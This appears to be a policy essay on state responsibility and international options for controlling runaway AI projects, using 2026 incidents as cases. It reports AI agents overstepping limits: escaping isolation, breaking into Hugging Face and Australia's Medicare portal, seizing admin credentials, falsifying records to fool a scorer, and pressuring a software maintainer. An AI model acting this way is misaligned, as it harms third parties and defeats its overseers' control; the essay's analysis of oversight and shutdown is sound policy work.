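International law already requires governments to control some dangers that they did not create. In October 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel, and more than forty sailors died. The International Court of Justice ruled in 1949 that Albania was responsible because it must have known about the mines and had failed to warn the ships, although the court did not find that Albania had laid them. It held that no state may knowingly let others use its territory to violate another state's rights.

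The Court would not presume that a government knows everything that happens on its soil. But because a state's control of its territory can prevent victims from collecting evidence, the Court let Britain rely on circumstantial evidence. It also held that Britain had violated Albanian sovereignty a few weeks after the explosions, when the Royal Navy swept the channel for mines without Albania's consent. By that reasoning, a state injured by another's AI project could be owed compensation and still have no right to go in and fix the problem itself.

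The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, completed two relevant sets of articles in 2001. Neither is a treaty, but courts often cite the first set, which covers state responsibility. Under that set, a state is not normally responsible for what a private company does unless the company is exercising governmental authority or acting on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. A government would therefore not be responsible for the actions of a private laboratory's runaway system, only for its own failure to supervise the laboratory.

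The second set covers hazardous activities that could cause significant harm across a border. Governments must require prior authorisation for these activities, have the risks assessed, and notify other states without delay in an emergency. They must take all appropriate measures but need not guarantee the result. Lawyers call this standard "due diligence", and it requires more care as the danger increases.

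Under the articles on responsibility, a state that can no longer comply with an obligation may excuse its breach by pleading force majeure, an irresistible or unforeseen event that made compliance materially impossible. It loses this excuse if its own conduct helped cause the situation or if it had accepted the risk. A government that had encouraged a laboratory to race ahead without supervision would therefore have difficulty pleading that nobody could stop the systems afterwards.

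An injured state may answer a breach with countermeasures, such as suspending its obligations under a trade agreement. These must be proportionate and aim to bring the other state back into compliance, and they may not involve force. The airstrikes and sabotage discussed in MAIM would need some other legal justification.

It is unclear how much of this applies to AI agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. The articles on hazardous activities cover harm through "physical consequences", a phrase written with dams and chemical plants in mind. They could cover an AI system that disabled a power station, but they would be a poor fit for copied files. For computer networks, a United Nations expert group agreed in 2015 that states should not knowingly let others use their territory for wrongful acts, but only as a voluntary norm. The United States has said that it does not see enough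 state practice to treat due diligence as a general legal obligation.

### An OpenAI agent in an Australian health portal

In June 2026, an unreleased OpenAI agent, in internal use at the company, gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent was researching medical spending and had already failed to reach non-public data at one Australian health agency. It lacked the usual safeguards of a public model. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said it accessed both public and non-public files (Prime Minister of Australia, *Press conference*, 2026). Investigators found no sign that it had seen patients' records.

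Albanese dated the breach to 18 June, according to Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026). Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails that a minister tabled in parliament, puts it in the early morning of 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, after a review of billions of past agent runs. OpenAI notified Australia on 10 September, 84 days after the date Albanese gave, or 83 days if both events are counted in Australian time.

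The notice went to a public inbox for security tips, where staff at Services Australia, which runs the portal, found it almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The prime minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute did not learn of the breach until nine days after OpenAI's email. Officials were not confident they knew what the agent had done until OpenAI briefed them on 22 September.

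OpenAI told ABC News (*'Extreme concern'*, 2026) that it had spent the time before the notice validating the facts and establishing what information the agent had accessed. This may well be true, but four weeks passed between the internal record and the email, and OpenAI could have sent a short warning first. Australian agencies had not noticed the intrusion themselves. In terms of the earlier calculation, *t* was low, and Canberra learned of the breach because the company chose to disclose it.

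The Australian government held OpenAI responsible. Albanese complained to Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, that it had taken "way too long" to inform the government and had done so in an unacceptable way. Neither Fortune nor ABC News reports any protest to Washington. Hollingworth's *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (2026) reports that Albanese also described the breach in a speech to the United Nations. His deputy, Richard Marles, called it "a warning about the technology being developed without safeguards" and said that nobody had asked the agent to break in. The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) says that the incident increased scrutiny of Australia's technology relations with the United States, but this is far from a demand that Washington control its laboratories.

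OpenAI apologised and promised an Australian task force to prevent further attacks, according to The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026). The Australian government then announced a dedicated AI safety regulator on 10 November, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The regulator would be able to penalise companies that broke safety rules, refused independent checks of their models or failed to report cyber incidents quickly.

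The government also accepted all 18 recommendations of the *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, an official inquiry by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet. One suggestion was a new crime of "failure to prevent", which a company would commit if its model engaged in harmful conduct that the company had not taken reasonable steps to stop. This is close to Corr's negligence doctrine, but applies to a company instead of a state. Albanese had said in September that the inquiry would examine whether OpenAI could face criminal charges. In November he did not directly answer a reporter who asked whether the company had escaped charges because it had not technically broken the law.

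The review also recommends mandatory safety reports with deadlines, which resembles the fix Levi rejected for Pakistan. It is more promising here because a regulator can fine a company for a late report without fining it for the escape, and the company's records show when it learned of the escape. The review mentions that OpenAI and Anthropic later revealed comparable incidents outside Australia. Canberra's talk of prosecution evidently did not stop the companies from disclosing incidents altogether, though nobody knows how many others they may have kept secret.

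Another recommendation is to encourage AI companies to open research, training and safety operations in Australia, so that the government has more leverage over them. Most of what OpenAI could lose was in the United States, beyond the reach of Australian regulators, so Australia might have been expected to take its complaint to Washington. It chose not to, which is some evidence against the view that governments should answer for their laboratories. The evidence is weak, because Albanese described the direct consequences as minor, the United States is Australia's closest military ally, and the company was willing to talk. A breach that shut down hospitals, or one by a Chinese laboratory, could have produced a very different response.

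A legal claim against the American government would also have been weak, because OpenAI apparently did not discover the breach until August, and the government could hardly have known sooner. A later claim would be easier to make, because each public incident makes it harder for a host government to say it could not have foreseen the next one. After the Australian case and the break-in at Hugging Face in July, American officials could no longer say they had no reason to expect such behaviour from OpenAI's agents.

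### What Washington and Beijing can order

A presidential order from early June 2026 asks companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess their most advanced models before release (Cameron, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, 2026). The scheme is voluntary and gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026). The review would not have caught the agent that entered the Medicare portal about two weeks later, because OpenAI was using that model internally.

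A second executive order, on "super intelligence", followed on 29 September, along with an accord between the White House and the industry. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

Two weeks later, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) nonetheless described a "de facto" licensing system. A voluntary request can work like a licence if companies fear what the government might do if they refuse. The administration had not published the framework behind the system, so outsiders did not know which models it covered. Nor did they know whether it prevented companies from sharing models with other governments, which would matter to Australia, for example. *AI ‘Regulation’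 in the Chokepoint State* (Heath, 2026) had already objected that the June order relied on broad executive discretion and sought to avoid ordinary rulemaking and accountability.

A president who wanted to halt a training run against a company's wishes would probably have to rely on older laws. In 2023 Joe Biden issued an order under the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute, requiring developers to report very large training runs. Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The act is meant to increase industrial production and is not well suited to stopping it. The Communications Act lets a president close or take over wire communication facilities after proclaiming a war or a threat of war. It is at best doubtful that this power covers a datacentre in peacetime, when the threat comes from the company's own software.

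Courts may also resist a takeover. In 1952 Harry Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled within two months that he had no authority to do so without Congress. A president facing an AI emergency could seize a laboratory before any court ruled, and a company frightened of its own systems might welcome the order. But a foreign government deciding whether to threaten Washington could not assume that the order would stand.

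Washington also could not work through a company's shareholders. On 26 October 2026, Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public. According to Fortune's report on the filing that month, the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board, and its trustees may not directly hold company stock. On almost everything else, a single share held through a company belonging to the seven co-founders carries 50.1 percent of the vote. That arrangement lasts until the holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. If Washington wanted Anthropic to stop a project, it would have to persuade the founders and the trust's directors or compel them by law, because outside investors could not outvote them.

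American states have their own powers over AI companies. A 2025 California law gave developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency services office. The law counted a loss of control only if it had caused death or injury, so it would probably not have applied to the Medicare breach. On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, alleging that it was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. The suit applies a negligence doctrine within one country, but it came four months after the attack, and a court case is better at making companies careful in future than at stopping a system that is already running. It also complicates a threat from a foreign government, because the officials most willing to confront OpenAI were in California's state government, with which other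 countries do not normally bargain.

China's government has shown that it can stop a large technology company abruptly. In November 2020 its regulators halted the stock market debut of Ant Group, a financial technology company, two days before trading was to begin. The Cybersecurity Law lets the authorities restrict network communications in a particular area during a major security incident if the State Council, the country's cabinet, approves. The Communist Party has committees inside many private companies, and managers have little prospect of defeating the state in court.

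However, Chinese officials may not know much more about AI research at their companies than American officials do. Rules from 2023 require companies to submit many generative AI services to a security assessment and to register their algorithms, but the rules exempt systems that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public in China. Fully automated AI research would fall under that exemption. Beijing could probably halt a project within hours of deciding to, but laboratory managers who follow orders can still fail to report a problem. They may be more reluctant to report bad news to a government that can ruin them.

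### Licences, shutdown powers and state takeover

A government that wanted more control over its laboratories could start by requiring a licence. To guard against a loss of control, the licence would have to cover training and internal use as well as public release. The government could then learn about a project before it began, and refuse permission instead of having to stop work already under way. Rivals could also ask for licensing, which any government with a working legislature can deliver.

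Licensing depends on having competent people to check compliance. Prins Ralson, who heads the Australian Computer Society, responded to the Australian government's plans by asking where the people qualified to test high-risk models would come from. If the government borrows them from the laboratories, they may be slow to find fault with former colleagues. Publishing the licensing rules also matters, because a rival that cannot read them will not be reassured by them and may suspect the government is using them to direct the industry towards military work.

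A law that allows officials to shut a project down imposes little burden until they use it. It would have to name who may give the order, and the laboratory would have to practise carrying it out, including at rented datacentres and on backup power. In the Australian case, news of the breach took nine days to reach the prime minister's office, which suggests that deciding to shut a project down could take longer than doing it. If AI systems did research at 100 times the human pace, as Hendrycks and colleagues imagine, each would do 900 days' worth of work in that time. A government might have to let the laboratory's own safety staff, or an official in the building, stop the systems first and explain afterwards.

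Shutdown powers create their own risks. A foreign saboteur could try to trigger a shutdown, and a government could use the threat of one to bully a company over something unrelated to safety. The government could also decline to use its power when it should. Legal authority raises *k*, but it does not reduce *c*, the advantage given up by stopping.

The most drastic remedy is for the state to take over the project. Officials could then give orders directly, without having to persuade founders or risk court injunctions. They could also impose military security and move the work to a site they chose. In November 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, to develop AI as capable as people. Its aim was to win a race rather than to prevent an accident, and rivals would probably assume the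 same of almost any takeover.

Hendrycks and colleagues object to an American Manhattan Project for superintelligence because they expect China to see it as a bid for dominance and respond with sabotage or a crash programme of its own. A private laboratory might also produce a dangerous system, but it has customers, foreign investors and staff who talk to journalists. A state project would probably shut out most of those observers, so rivals would have to guess its purpose from its secrecy. If they guessed wrong, they might attack a project that its operators had under control.

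A government takeover of the laboratory would also change the state's legal position. The agents would belong to an organ of the state, so the government would be directly responsible for what they did and could no longer say that it had supervised a private company as well as it could. That might make officials more careful, but it would also give them a stronger motive to hide an escape, because they would be admitting to an intrusion by the state itself.

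The gain in control may be small by comparison. In the earlier example, a shutdown law and officials on site raised the chance of obedience to 90%. A government takeover that made obedience certain would raise *k* only from 0.225 to 0.25, and the left side of the condition from 33.75 to 37.5. If owning the project also made the government more attached to it, so that *c* rose from 30 to 40, the threat would stop working. These numbers are invented, but officials who have staked their careers and a large budget on a national project will probably find it at least as hard to abandon as a company's.

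A government takeover makes more sense as a last resort, when a laboratory has defied an order or its managers have lost control of its systems and asked for help. Even then, the government could reassure its rivals by letting foreign observers watch it shut the systems down. A rival that threatens a government for having too little control over its laboratory should therefore say which powers it wants the government to acquire. If the rival just demands more control, the government may nationalise the laboratory, and the project could become more secretive while its systems remain as hard to stop.

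## The view that other states should help, not threaten

A government that loses control of its AI systems is in danger from them and may be the first to suffer, so both it and its rivals want the systems stopped. People who favour helping such a government see little point in threatening it, since it already has a strong reason to act and lacks only the means. Other countries could warn it about what its systems are doing abroad, lend it engineers, or shut down copies running on their own servers.

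In the first calculation, a threat raises *D*, the punishment, while help raises *k*, the amount by which the government can lower the chance of disaster. Help might lower that chance even when *k* is zero, because *k* measures only what the government can do alone.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that rivals share an interest even before anything goes wrong. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, would match the most competent people at every mental task.) Supporters of a race to AGI see a prisoner's dilemma. A country scores 4 if it races alone, 3 if neither country races, 2 if both do, and 0 if only the other one does, so racing is the better choice whatever the other country does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum object that racing also endangers the winner, whose systems might resist control. If, for illustration, this danger took 2 points from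 each country whenever anyone raced, racing alone would be worth 2, less than the 3 for mutual restraint. Each country would then hold back if it trusted the other to do so, but would race if it expected the other to race, because 0 is better than minus 2.

A government in trouble would need the same kind of trust before it asked for help. Its interests also overlap only partly with those of its rivals. Both sides want to avoid a disaster, but the government probably hopes to contain its systems and resume the project, while its rivals would prefer the project to end. The government may therefore ask for less help than it needs, or ask later than it should.

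### Earlier help between adversaries

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, it left tens of thousands of nuclear weapons in the hands of governments that could barely pay the guards. That December, the US Congress passed a law sponsored by Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar that let the Pentagon spend up to 400 million dollars on securing and dismantling the weapons. The Nunn-Lugar programme paid for safer railway wagons, storage containers and fences, and for crews to cut up missiles, silos and submarines. By the end of 1996, Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus had sent all their warheads to Russia. Over two decades, the programme helped deactivate more than 7,600 warheads.

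What happened in Kazakhstan in 1994 comes close to what the supporters of help want for AI. Kazakhstan had inherited about 600 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, which was stored in a poorly guarded factory. Its government told American diplomats about it, and an American team packed the uranium and flew it to Tennessee. Kazakhstan received compensation and was not punished for its poor security.

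The programme typically cost several hundred million dollars a year, and some of that was wasted. The Pentagon spent nearly 100 million dollars on a plant to dispose of Russian rocket fuel, then learned that Russia had used the fuel for commercial space launches. Critics complained that American aid freed Russian money for new weapons. Russia also restricted access to its warhead storage sites, let the original agreement lapse in 2013, and ended most of the remaining joint security work the following year.

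Russia accepted help largely because it was short of money. Neither the United States nor China would be short of money in an AI emergency. They would be more likely to lack knowledge, and the history of weapon locks is a better guide to sharing knowledge. A permissive action link is a coded lock that stops anyone without the code from arming a nuclear weapon. The United States began fitting them in the early 1960s and let the Soviet Union know about them, because a lock on a Soviet warhead also protected Americans. Sharing the principle cost almost nothing and required no inspectors.

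Sharing the details of nuclear weapon locks has been difficult. The United States turned down a Chinese request for help with them in the 1990s. After 2001 it spent almost $100 million helping Pakistan guard its arsenal, but The New York Times reported in 2007 that it had withheld the locks. American officials worried that sharing them might break the law or reveal how American weapons worked, while Pakistani officials suspected that an American lock might contain a hidden kill switch. An AI laboratory could similarly describe how it monitors its systems without handing over the software. But for a capable AI system that resists control, engineers have no method as dependable as the lock on a warhead.

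Neither precedent obliged anyone to help in an emergency. *Mutually Assured Support* (Fischhoff, Atran and Sageman, 2008) proposed such a duty for nuclear terrorism. If a nuclear weapon of at least one kiloton exploded in a participating country, the other participants would immediately do everything they could to catch those involved, hand them over and prevent further attacks. In return, the attacked country would promise not to retaliate against any participant that did so.

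Much of the benefit would come before any attack. The participants would have to work out how to share secret intelligence and coordinate police forces that distrust one another, which would make plots harder to carry out. A country would also have to show that it could keep its promises, which might prompt it to guard its nuclear material better. Fischhoff and colleagues would let a country without the resources to act ask richer allies to supply them or take over its duties, so it would not automatically risk punishment for being unable to act.

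The bargain's weak point is that the attacked country alone decides whether others have helped enough. Fischhoff and colleagues think its voters would accept nothing less. But a government that has just lost a city may not judge fairly, and a country that expects an unfair verdict has less reason to own up. An explosion is also an unmistakable trigger for the agreement, but if states waited for a runaway AI system to do comparable damage, the best chance to stop it might already have passed. For AI, the duty to help would have to begin when a government reported an escape.

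### What AI rescuers would need beforehand

The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, after messages during the Cuban missile crisis had taken hours to arrive. An AI hotline would need staff on duty at all times, so that no warning sat unread as OpenAI's warning to Australia did. The staff would have to understand the technology and be able to reach both a laboratory and a head of government. They would also need a secure way to confirm who was speaking, since AI systems that had broken into government networks might forge a message.

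A hotline helps only if both sides answer it. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. A prior agreement on what each side must report makes silence harder to excuse. Under a 1971 agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union had to notify each other at once of any accidental or unauthorised incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and risk a war, and the weapon's owner had to try to make it harmless. An AI agreement could require reports of two events that are easier to define than "loss of control": a system entering a foreign network without permission, and a laboratory finding a copy of its model running outside the laboratory's control.

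Governments would also need an emergency plan. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025), a report from the research organisation RAND Europe, covers how to detect an incident, whom to alert, and how to contain the damage. A plan for foreign help could borrow from the convention on assistance that governments adopted in 1986, five months after the Chernobyl nuclear accident. Under it, countries tell the International Atomic Energy Agency in advance which experts and equipment they could send. The country in trouble specifies what it needs and directs the work on its own territory, and the helpers keep what they learn confidential. For AI, countries might list engineers who can search a cloud provider's servers for stolen copies of the AI. Those engineers would need to rehearse with the laboratories, because they could hardly learn an unfamiliar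 datacentre during a crisis.

The most ambitious form of help is a shutdown mechanism that more than one state can trigger, like the joint off-switches in the MAIM proposal. If either of two states could stop a project alone, it could act quickly, but it could also fake alarm to sabotage a competitor. Requiring both to agree would prevent this abuse, but a host government that refused to believe it had lost control could then block the shutdown. A compromise would let either state impose a short pause, perhaps 48 hours, and require both to agree to extend it.

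Such a mechanism could use chips that stop working unless they receive a fresh licence, an idea that Kulp and colleagues at RAND examined in 2024. Two governments could share the power to issue licences, and a runaway project would halt when they stopped issuing them. This would work even if the laboratory refused to cooperate. But manufacturers would have to build the feature into the chips years in advance, and copies of the AI running on older chips would be unaffected. AI systems good at hacking might also bypass it.

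### Where diplomacy stood at the end of 2026

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping took a first step when they met in Washington in September 2026 and their governments agreed to hold talks on AI's risks and benefits and to create a channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are nearly identical except that the American one uses Trump's preferred name for the technology, "super intelligence". According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the two countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. Those communications could matter as much as the AI channel, because a military that detects an intrusion may assume that a government ordered it.

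Cory Alpert notes in The Straits Times' *US v China* (2026) that news of the OpenAI agent's intrusion in Australia broke on the second day of Xi's visit. In Alpert's view, the incident raised the possibility that AI systems could commit hostile acts without any political decision to do so.

Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that nobody had said which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. On 10 November, Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and wanted to prevent misunderstandings between them, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, the governments still had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what should follow an alert,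 according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The article cites Christopher LaRoche's warning in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

Through the channel, the two governments have therefore agreed to warn each other, but neither has promised to help the other. Closer cooperation looked unlikely after the two leaders met again in Shenzhen. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Xi called for AI to remain under human control, while Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation. The two governments could still agree to help each other in an emergency without agreeing on global rules.

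On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" on AI, which he hopes to agree during Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four aims. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should disclose risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check developers' work. The public should be confident that AI serves good ends and stays out of the hands of "bad actors".

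None of these aims would oblige one country to rescue another, but Burnham also offered other governments the expertise of Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models. Like Nunn-Lugar aid, this help builds up a government's abilities before it needs them. China might accept it more readily from Britain than from the United States, though Britain is a close American ally.

Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) concludes that Britain can lead on preventing a loss of control but needs the cooperation of the United States and China. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Britain intends to seek international agreement before introducing its own dedicated AI law. Britain would then be asking other countries to accept safeguards before it had written them into such a law itself.

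### Why help might fail or make matters worse

A government that expects a rescue may take more risks. In the first calculation, a government with *k* at 0.35 stopped its project without any threat, because the left side was 35 and it would lose only 30 by stopping. Suppose it now believes that foreign help would avert one disaster in five. The loss it expects if it continues to a disaster falls from 100 to 80, so the left side falls to 28. That is less than the 30 it would lose by stopping, so it continues the project.

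Helpers can reduce this danger by promising emergency help only to governments that have admitted inspectors and practised a shutdown. A rescue would also be unpleasant for the host, since foreign engineers would see its most valuable technology and might insist on destroying it. But other countries would probably help even an unprepared government if its AI systems threatened them too, and that government would know this.

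The host's fear for its secrets may be a bigger obstacle. When the Russian submarine *Kursk* sank in August 2000, Britain and Norway offered to help, but Russia didn't accept until four days after the sinking. Norwegian divers opened the hatch on the ninth day and found no survivors. At least 23 of the 118 crew had survived the explosions, but they probably died within hours, so accepting sooner might not have saved them. Five years later, nets and cables trapped a small Russian submarine off Kamchatka. Russia asked for help within about a day, a British team cut the submarine free with a remote-controlled vehicle, and all seven men survived.

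A state that let in foreign engineers to find a fault in its AI would have more to hide than a submarine's layout. The engineers might copy the model, learn how the laboratory trained it, or leave a way back into its network. The state could lower the risk by asking for advice without giving access, or by inviting engineers from a country with no competing project. Kyle Chan, a Brookings Institution fellow cited by EconoTimes, suggests that the United States and China start by exchanging limited, non-sensitive technical information. This is a sensible way to build trust, but engineers can do little to repair systems they are not allowed to see.

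Help could also come too late. If AI research moved as fast as Hendrycks and colleagues imagine, foreign engineers could not negotiate access, travel and learn the systems quickly enough. Help that requires no travel is the most likely to arrive in time. For example, other states could warn the host about a hacked network or search for copies of the AI running in their own countries. If the loss of control were irrecoverable, neither the host nor its rescuers could stop the systems, but other states could still help protect hospitals, power grids and water supplies.

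### Leniency for a government that reports early

Rivals can both help and threaten. In the first calculation, the threat alone failed when *k* was 0.125. Help that raised *k* to 0.25 would also fail alone, but the two together would work.

Because a threat also gives the government a reason to hide its trouble, rivals could promise a smaller punishment to a government that reports promptly. Let *r* be the share of the punishment that such a government still suffers. As before, *t* is the chance that others would trace a concealed escape to it, and *H* is what foreign help is worth to it. Reporting pays when

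H > (r − t) × D

With D at 50, t at 0.3 and H at 10, the government will report as long as *r* is below 0.5. Rivals could therefore keep almost half the punishment as a reason to be careful, and the government would still report. They need to offer less leniency as detection improves, and at t = 0.9 they would not need to offer any.

Competition regulators have tried something similar with companies that secretly fix prices. In 1993 the US Justice Department promised automatic immunity from prosecution to the first cartel member to confess before an investigation began. Applications for immunity rose from about one a year to about one a month, partly because each company feared that another would confess first. A government hiding an AI escape has no partner that could confess first, though it might worry that a laboratory employee or a hacked company abroad would reveal the escape. The reward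 for confessing should shrink with each day of delay, because a government that can confess later on the same terms may wait to see whether anyone notices.

A promise not to retaliate against a state that promptly reports an escape would be hard to keep after serious harm, because voters in the damaged countries might demand retaliation. Governments could make the promise harder to break by writing it into a treaty and letting a panel of other countries decide whether a report had been prompt. They could keep the full threat for a government that concealed an escape or refused help that posed no risk to its secrets, such as a list of foreign servers running its AI systems. Even a government with no other way to stop those systems could accept such a list.

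## How much control exists today, and who could tell if it were lost

A government can report an escape early, or give in to a threat over one, only if it knows one has happened. The disagreements described so far stem partly from different assumptions about whether and when it would know. People who would threaten early, or tie threats to visible conditions, expect a period in which control is weakening but a government can still act. People who expect threats to fail think this period will be short, or that nobody will recognise it until it has ended.

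Before 2026, both sides were mostly guessing. In the summer of 2026, several AI companies found that their agents had broken into other organisations' computers, and they published detailed accounts of the break-ins.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit software flaws, and it had turned off some safeguards to see the models' full ability. Each agent had to break into a program and retrieve a hidden code, called a flag. Some of the tasks were impossible, and 198 of the 898 had never been solved by any of OpenAI's models, according to the company's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

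Agents stuck on these tasks looked for ways to cheat. OpenAI had meant to keep them apart from one another and off the internet, but the agents got around both restrictions. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents, out of tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. Of the 533 agents already active on the board when the attack began, more than 90 percent took part.

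The agents wrote out their reasoning as they worked, so their motive is fairly clear. Many had already obtained their flags by cheating. They expected an automated scorer to read the record of their work and disqualify them, and METR thinks they broke into Hugging Face more to learn how that scorer worked than to steal answers. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the attack did nothing for their scores. The agents recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks but joined because they thought it would help the group.

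The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also read 956 secrets stored on OpenAI's own systems, including credentials from its security monitoring tool. By 19 July agents had administrator control of a cluster of OpenAI's research computers. OpenAI's technical report says that on the same day, agents running on a different model in a separate test used material the earlier agents had left behind to regain administrator access to one internal system.

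People at OpenAI had noticed parts of this much earlier. An agent left the first note for other agents on 12 May, during training. In late May an internal team saw an agent using the message board and saw agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm, and the staff on call traced it to the same kind of test but advised that there was no need to stop the test. On 5 July, after the agents' traffic knocked out an internal server, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of the server. The responders took it offline and rebuilt it, which happened to erase the messages. The tests resumed on 7 July, and by the next day the agents had a new message board and were back on the internet. OpenAI says the leaders handling the July incident did not know how significant the messages were.

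OpenAI did not stop the attack on Hugging Face. Many of the agents' runs ended early on 12 July, for reasons METR could not establish, and Hugging Face cut off the remaining access on 13 July. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July. OpenAI then contacted it as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). On 19 July another alarm led OpenAI to investigate its own systems. The next day it warned Hugging Face about some stolen credentials, learned that Hugging Face had already replaced them, and realised that both companies were investigating the same agents.

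Shutting everything down took longer than stopping the tests. In the first hours of 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. By 23 July, staff had reported shutting down all work using that family of models, but they later found one more version and shut it down on 29 July.

This was a recoverable loss of control, since people could still find out and stop the agents. The amount by which stopping lowers the danger, *k*, was probably high throughout, because an order to halt the tests would have worked. So for nearly eight weeks, from late May to 19 July, control was slipping and OpenAI could have acted, which supports the people who expect such a period. But the right people didn't understand what was happening during those weeks, and a foreign threat would not have changed that. In early July OpenAI could have told Washington in good faith that it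 had found the problem and fixed it.

### What the break-in says about more capable systems

Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) objects that calling such agents "rogue" treats software like a person and hides more important issues, which in this case include impossible tasks and a shared server that let agents leave one another notes. OpenAI found that the safeguards in its public products would have flagged the activity. On this reading, the break-in was a serious engineering failure, and better engineering would prevent another.

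That account of the cause is fair but only partly reassuring. A laboratory that automated its research would run powerful models internally, where OpenAI's safeguards were weakest. OpenAI also found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for probing their surroundings, so the problem went beyond one badly designed test. Repairing the server did not remove what the model had learned. The model behind most of the activity had gone through training while the first message board existed, and the agents rebuilt the board a day after the tests resumed.

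The agents were also easy to catch. They wrote their plans in plain text, flooded a server until it failed, and got in one another's way. Some falsified parts of their own records, but whenever METR could identify a reason, they were trying to fool the automated scorer rather than a person. The agents were trying to get a passing score, not to keep themselves running. Agents trying to avoid a shutdown would have had a much better use for the credentials to OpenAI's monitoring tool.

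OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". Cotra (2026), who had helped investigate it, agrees in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* but adds that it "might be the last one we get". The events of July 2026 don't show how long people would take to stop systems that were actively hiding from them. The nine days between the first and last shutdowns are best read as a minimum for an organisation as unprepared as OpenAI was.

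### What laboratories know about their own systems

Anthropic had similar trouble and took longer to find some of it. After searching about 141,000 transcripts (records of what a model wrote and did), it announced on 30 July that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems in three cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a fourth case, from January. Staff found it in August while gathering transcripts to share with METR, in a set that the earlier search had missed. The company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked most relevant, and found nothing else as serious.

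The larger search is good evidence that Anthropic had not overlooked many more incidents of this kind. But the January record had gone unnoticed in the company's files for about seven months. The delays for the other known cases were shorter, but still long compared with how fast agents work.

| What happened in 2026 | When it began | When those in charge understood it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
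| OpenAI agents ran code on Hugging Face's servers | 11 July | 20 July | 9 days |
| An OpenAI agent entered Australia's Medicare portal | 18 June | By 12 August | Up to 8 weeks |
| OpenAI agents began leaving one another messages | 12 May | After 19 July | About 10 weeks |
| An early Claude Opus 4.6 gained access to an outside system | January | August | About 7 months |

The delay was shortest in the case where the victim had noticed the attack on its own, and even then OpenAI made the connection only by talking to Hugging Face.

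Government experts can also fail to contain AI models. In July 2026, models that Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing took unauthorised actions against real people. AISI (2026) reports that in the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting the code. Nobody was harmed. A government that puts its own officials in charge of an AI company's systems should not assume that the officials will contain those systems better than the company did.

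Laboratories also try to judge how dangerous their models are before anything goes wrong. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's models probably lack strong hidden abilities and are very unlikely to be severely misaligned in a way it has missed. But if such a misalignment did exist throughout a model's behaviour, the company considers it only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe.

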